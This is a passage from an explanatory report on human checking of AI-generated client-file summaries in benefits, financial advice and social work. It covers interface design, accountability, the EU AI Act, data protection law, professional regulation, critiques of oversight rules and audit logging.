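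The summary shows a few words from the original note, with its date, beside each statement. It also has fixed headings for matters that often change the advice, such as how the client has asked the office to contact her, who else acts for her and which deadlines are running. If the search misses the agreement to write to her, the heading reads "Contact arrangements: none found", so the adviser can see the gap and ask about it. None of the experiments tested such headings, but the headings would give the adviser a set list to work through, like the one the default-judgment reviewers had.

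The adviser drafts her advice before the screen recommends anything. The software then compares her draft with the whole file, using a separate search so that it doesn't repeat the first search's omissions. If she has written "rebook the appointment", a message appears: "In year two the office agreed to contact this client by letter." She sees it while she can still change what she tells Mrs Pryce. If the software finds no conflict, it lists the records it searched but doesn't show the green tick.

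If an adviser thinks a statement is wrong, she clicks once to flag it and a colleague traces the original entry. Managers don't count her flags or her agreements with the software when they assess her. Instead, they have someone read a sample of files in full and judge the advice.

Before buying the system, the office can test it on old files in which staff have already found the facts that matter. The office removes some of those facts from the summaries, gives one group of advisers this screen and another group an ordinary summary, and counts the clients in each group who would have received wrong advice. The test should also include many files with faultless summaries, to measure how much time the extra steps add and how many correct suggestions they lead advisers to reject.

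## Who answers for the advice

Some wrong suggestions will reach clients however an office designs its check, and somebody then has to answer for them. This accountability can mean three things. Legal liability means having to pay compensation or face a penalty. A duty to explain means having to give a client, manager or court the reasons for a decision. Power over the outcome means having the authority, time and information to get the decision right.

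Suppose Mrs Pryce takes her question to an advice charity that has helped her for years and keeps its own long file on her. The charity's assistant omits the agreement to write from its summary and suggests that she accept the cut. Her adviser has only ten minutes, too little to read the file, and passes the suggestion on. Mrs Pryce then misses the deadline to challenge the cut.

| | Legal liability | Duty to explain | Power to prevent the error |
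|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser | Yes, if she was negligent, though the charity would normally pay | Yes, in her case note | Little, because she had no time to look for the missing note |
| Charity | Yes, for its staff's negligence | Yes, if Mrs Pryce complains | Yes, because it chose the tool and sets the length of appointments |
| Software supplier | Depends largely on its contract | Usually only to the charity | Yes, because it can improve the search |

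The adviser could have rejected the suggestion with one click, but the reason to reject it was in a note she hadn't seen. She is therefore exposed to blame, and possibly to a legal claim, for an error she had little power to prevent.

### Oversight under the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act, a 2024 law that regulates AI by level of risk, requires suppliers to design "high-risk" systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret, disregard or reverse its output, and stop the system. Suppliers must also enable them to remain aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

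Awareness alone probably won't achieve much, since in the European hiring and lending experiment a warning didn't change how often professionals followed a biased model. The requirement that oversight be effective is more demanding. A regulator could ask a supplier for evidence that reviewers catch errors, but the article sets no minimum for how many they must catch.

These duties don't apply yet. The high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), they will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses on the Act's high-risk list and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.

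The list includes software that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits and services, or to reduce or withdraw them, and software that assesses people's creditworthiness. It doesn't include investment advice or ordinary customer service, and it doesn't name the screening of child-protection calls. A British benefits office is outside the Act unless its system's output is used in the EU.

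A supplier may also argue that a client summary is exempt. The Act exempts a listed tool that only prepares for an assessment, if the tool poses no significant risk of harm and does not materially influence the decision. This exemption fits a tool that sorts files by date much better than one that selects which six lines an official reads about Mrs Pryce. It does not cover tools that profile people, which means using personal data to evaluate things such as their health, reliability or behaviour. A summary that flags a client as "at risk" would probably count as profiling.

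### When a person's involvement counts

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if the decision has a legal or similarly significant effect on them. The right has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises. Under the first two, people can still ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

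European regulators' 2018 guidance says that an organisation can't avoid Article 22 of the GDPR with a token human check. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice went further, ruling in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score.

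In the UK, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with a test under which a decision counts as solely automated if it has no "meaningful human involvement". Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision depends on profiling. The Act permits more solely automated decisions than Article 22 did, but keeps tighter limits on those that use sensitive data such as health records. An organisation that makes a significant decision solely by automated means must tell the person about it and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

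An official may have full authority to refuse Mrs Pryce's cut but approve it after reading only a faulty summary. Under the European guidance, the official hasn't considered all the relevant data. The British Act doesn't say how much of a file a reviewer must read, so an office could argue that the official's involvement was meaningful.

| Use of the assistant | EU AI Act, Article 14 | EU GDPR, Article 22 | UK test of 2025 |
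|---|---|---|---|
| Software cuts a benefit without any review | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| An official relies on a risk score to cut it | Covered | Covered if the score in effect decides | Covered if her involvement isn't meaningful |
| An official reads a summary, then decides | Disputable | Covered only if her review is a token one | Covered if her involvement isn't meaningful |
| A charity adviser suggests accepting the cut | Generally not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
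| A financial adviser recommends an investment | Not on the high-risk list | Generally not covered | Generally not covered |

The last two rows describe most of what advisers do. The client makes the final choice, so the adviser's recommendation usually isn't a "decision" under these laws, even when the client has no practical way to question it. Few AI uses in finance are fully automated anyway. Financial Reporter's *AI is changing mortgage broking* cites a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of British financial firms, in which 55% of reported AI uses involved some automated decision-making but only 2% were fully autonomous.

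Other parts of data protection law may help Mrs Pryce more. She can generally ask for a copy of the data an organisation holds about her and have inaccurate facts corrected, whether or not a person reviewed them. These rights apply to the charity's file as well as the benefits office's. But she won't think to ask for a summary unless she knows it exists.

### Financial advisers

Under British financial regulation, a firm must learn enough about a client's knowledge, finances and aims to judge whether an investment is suitable before recommending it. The firm must generally explain its reasoning to a retail client in writing. It must also supervise its advisers and keep records that let the regulator check its work. Under a rule the UK inherited from the EU, using an electronic system to make a recommendation doesn't reduce the firm's responsibility for assessing suitability.

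A client who loses money can complain about the firm to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which can order the firm to pay compensation. This puts much of the liability on the firm, which chose the software and decided how long advisers get with each client. In a one-person firm, the adviser bears that liability herself, and she may have bought the assistant as part of a larger package she can't inspect.

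In October 2026 the FCA published examples of good and poor practice in *AI in financial services* (2026). According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026), the examples cover tools that staff use to support decisions, including tools from outside suppliers. Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026) stresses that the examples create no new rules, and advises firms to be ready to explain who oversees each AI model from day to day and who is ultimately accountable for it.

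Staff can also lack the power to act on problems. National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* reports that some firms introduced AI tools before settling who was responsible for them. When risks emerged, staff had no clear way to escalate a problem or challenge a decision. Other firms had gaps in their documentation. The FCA wants human oversight to be meaningful, not a box-ticking exercise. Financial Reporter similarly notes that an approval step offers little protection if the adviser can't assess or challenge the output.

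Financial Reporter also suggests that a tool that summarises a document may need lighter controls than one that influences a customer's mortgage options. That is reasonable for a lender's brochure. But a summary of a client's history influences her options if it leaves out a debt or an illness, so lighter controls would be a mistake there.

### Social workers

Responsibility in social work falls more heavily on the individual. Social Work England's *Professional standards guidance* explains that the standards apply to every registered social worker in every role, and that meeting them is a continuing condition of registration. The *Professional standards* require a social worker to keep clear and accurate records that document how she reaches her decisions, and to clarify who is accountable for work she delegates. The standards don't specify whether using software counts as delegation, but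 the duty to keep accurate records applies however she produces a note.

Social Work England's *The emerging use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in social work*, which summarises two studies from 2025, found that it wasn't always clear whether the social worker, their manager or the software's developer was accountable for AI outputs. Many respondents thought social workers should be responsible for the accuracy of their records. According to the regulator's summary, employers are responsible for buying suitable tools, checking the quality of their output and supervising their use.

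That division works only if employers do their part. Of the 155 social workers who answered the survey, 24% had used generative AI without direction from their employer. A social worker who does this takes on a risk that her employer may not know about. But many others use a tool their council chose. The Ada Lovelace Institute has warned that these workers could face "professional or legal repercussions" for the tool's mistakes, according to Professional Social Work Magazine. Eichler (2026) reports the researchers' concern that social workers may carry a disproportionate share of the risk.

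In November 2026, the government published national guidance for England, the Department for Education's *Artificial intelligence (AI) in social care* (2026). The guidance is non-statutory, so it doesn't by itself create new legal duties. The accompanying press release, the Department of Health and Social Care's *New AI guidance to cut paperwork and free more time for care* (2026), lists searching complex case histories as one use of AI. In the release, Isabelle Trowler, the chief social worker for children, says organisations must take responsibility for governing AI and supporting its use.

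The press release also shows how an organisation can weaken a check without meaning to. According to the release, an AI tool in Swindon cut the average assessment conversation from 90 minutes to 30, and the write-up from four hours to an hour and a half. Clients lost nothing if the conversations were shorter because nobody had to stop and type, but if social workers asked fewer questions, they learned less that would help them catch errors in the notes.

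### Do oversight rules protect clients or tools?

Ben Green, an American scholar of technology policy, thinks rules that require human oversight can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he reviewed 41 policies, many of which allow an agency to use a risky tool if a person oversees it. Green argues that people generally can't provide the oversight these policies expect, so the tool remains risky but looks safe enough to adopt. He adds that the policies let the agency and the supplier blame the person overseeing the tool when something goes wrong.

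He would instead require the agency to show that the tool is appropriate and that its proposed oversight works. The public could then review that case before the agency could adopt the tool.

The evidence supports Green only in part. Los Angeles caseworkers couldn't tell good suggestions from bad, but hotline workers in Allegheny County were less likely to follow wrong scores, and reviewers of default judgments caught most of their assistant's errors. The claim that people can't oversee these tools is therefore too strong. But Green is right to demand evidence, because the results vary so much with the task and the information people have that an agency can't assume its own check will work.

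In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares the human overseer of a complex system to the part of a car that crumples to protect the driver. When the system fails, people blame the nearest human operator, even if she had little control, and the system's reputation survives. One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A control panel light led operators to believe that a valve had closed, but it showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. The valve was stuck open, and much of the blame fell on the operators. Mrs Pryce's adviser is in a similar position if she sees a finished summary on her screen but the search behind it missed the crucial note.

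Defenders of human involvement reply that catching errors is only one reason for it. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price list others, including giving reasons for a decision and protecting the dignity of the person it affects. A caseworker can also respond to circumstances that a form has no field for. And a claimant who wants to appeal needs someone who can listen and has the authority to decide differently.

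Australia's Robodebt scheme shows what can happen when staff lose that discretion. Between 2015 and 2019, the government raised welfare debts by averaging people's annual income across the year, with much less checking by staff than before. It later agreed to refund about 470,000 debts. Officials who looked at payslips could have seen that many people had earned their money in only part of the year, but their discretion would have protected people only if they had been free to reject the averaging method, which was unlawful. Officials ordered to apply it would have produced the same wrong debts.

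Green's argument and this reply are compatible. An office can keep a person in charge so that Mrs Pryce has someone to appeal to, without treating that person's presence as proof that the software is safe. The appeal must go to someone who reads the file, because a second official who read only the same summary would probably repeat the mistake.

### What carers think of the check

*What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking tools* (Meers, Leishman and colleagues, 2026) reports the University of York experiment with English carers in full. The experiment had 1,102 participants, about half of whom looked after someone who had been through a care assessment. The sample wasn't representative of all carers. Each participant read about a social worker assessing "Alex", who has mobility problems, and rated the process on nine measures of fairness. The table gives average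 ratings out of five for some of these measures.

| The process... | Social worker's typed notes | AI notes, checked | AI notes, unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave enough information for a fair decision | 3.66 | 3.69 | 2.86 |
| Was transparent | 3.63 | 3.65 | 2.78 |
| Gave Alex enough control | 3.36 | 3.14 | 2.37 |
| Treated Alex as a person | 3.85 | 3.49 | 2.76 |
| Respected Alex's privacy | 3.96 | 3.38 | 3.01 |

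Unchecked AI notes scored significantly lower than checked ones on eight of the nine measures. Checked AI notes and the social worker's own notes did not differ significantly on six, including transparency, where the tiny gap could easily be due to chance. The social worker's own notes did better on the other three, which were privacy, treating Alex as a person, and collecting no more information than necessary. Checking therefore removed most of the objection to AI notes, but it couldn't offset the drawbacks of recording the whole conversation.

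The checked version described a more thorough check than some social workers carry out, so the ratings show what carers think of a good check. In written comments, some participants wanted the person being assessed to see and correct the summary too. For Mrs Pryce, this would be more useful than being told that somebody had reviewed it, because she knows about the agreement to write and the reviewer may not.

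### Records that can reconstruct a decision

To find out why Mrs Pryce got the wrong advice, the charity needs to know what her adviser saw and did. Five records would show most of this.

| Record | What it can prove | What it can't prove |
|---|---|---|
| Source passages shown | Which notes the software put in front of her | That she read them |
| The suggestion | What the software proposed that day | Whether it was right |
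| Her edits | What she changed | Why she changed it, or what she told the client |
| Her reason for an override | What she gave as her reason at the time | That this was her real reason |
| Time spent | That she can't have read everything, if the time was very short | That she was reading, if the time was long |

Suppose the log records that the software displayed eight notes and suggested accepting the cut, and that the adviser closed the summary after 40 seconds without editing it. A 600-word summary would take about two and a half minutes to read at a normal pace, so if it was that long, she skimmed it at best. A manager who saw only the time and the outcome would probably conclude that she had been careless. But the agreement wasn't in the list of passages, so reading the summary carefully wouldn't have revealed it either.

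To establish that, a reviewer also has to know what the file contained that day, because staff may have added or corrected notes since. The charity should therefore keep dated versions of the file, along with the version of the software. It also needs the adviser's own note of the conversation, since none of the five records would show whether Mrs Pryce mentioned her hearing.

Offices also have to decide how long to keep these records. The AI Act will require organisations to keep the automatic logs of high-risk systems for at least six months, but a client may take much longer to discover bad advice. British consumers can generally complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service up to six years after the event, and sometimes later. Keeping everything that long is costly and creates another store of sensitive information about clients. An office could keep full records of decisions that put a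 client's income or safety at risk, and delete the rest sooner.

The same log records how fast each adviser works and how often she disagrees with the software. A manager could easily use this to rank advisers. Workers in one experiment relied less on AI when an evaluator could see how much they relied on it. Advisers might also leave summaries open after they finish reading, so that they appear to spend longer checking. To avoid these problems, an office could use individual logs only to investigate complaints and review a random sample of cases, and give managers only team totals.

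Override reasons can also become box-ticking. If an adviser has to type a reason only when she rejects a suggestion, she may accept more wrong ones, as crowdworkers did when flagging an error meant typing a correction. A drop-down menu is quicker, but busy staff will tend to pick the first option that fits. The office could instead ask for a one-sentence reason in every high-stakes case, whether or not the adviser agrees with the software. A reason such as "She can't follow phone calls" would then explain the adviser's advice to both Mrs Pryce and an auditor.
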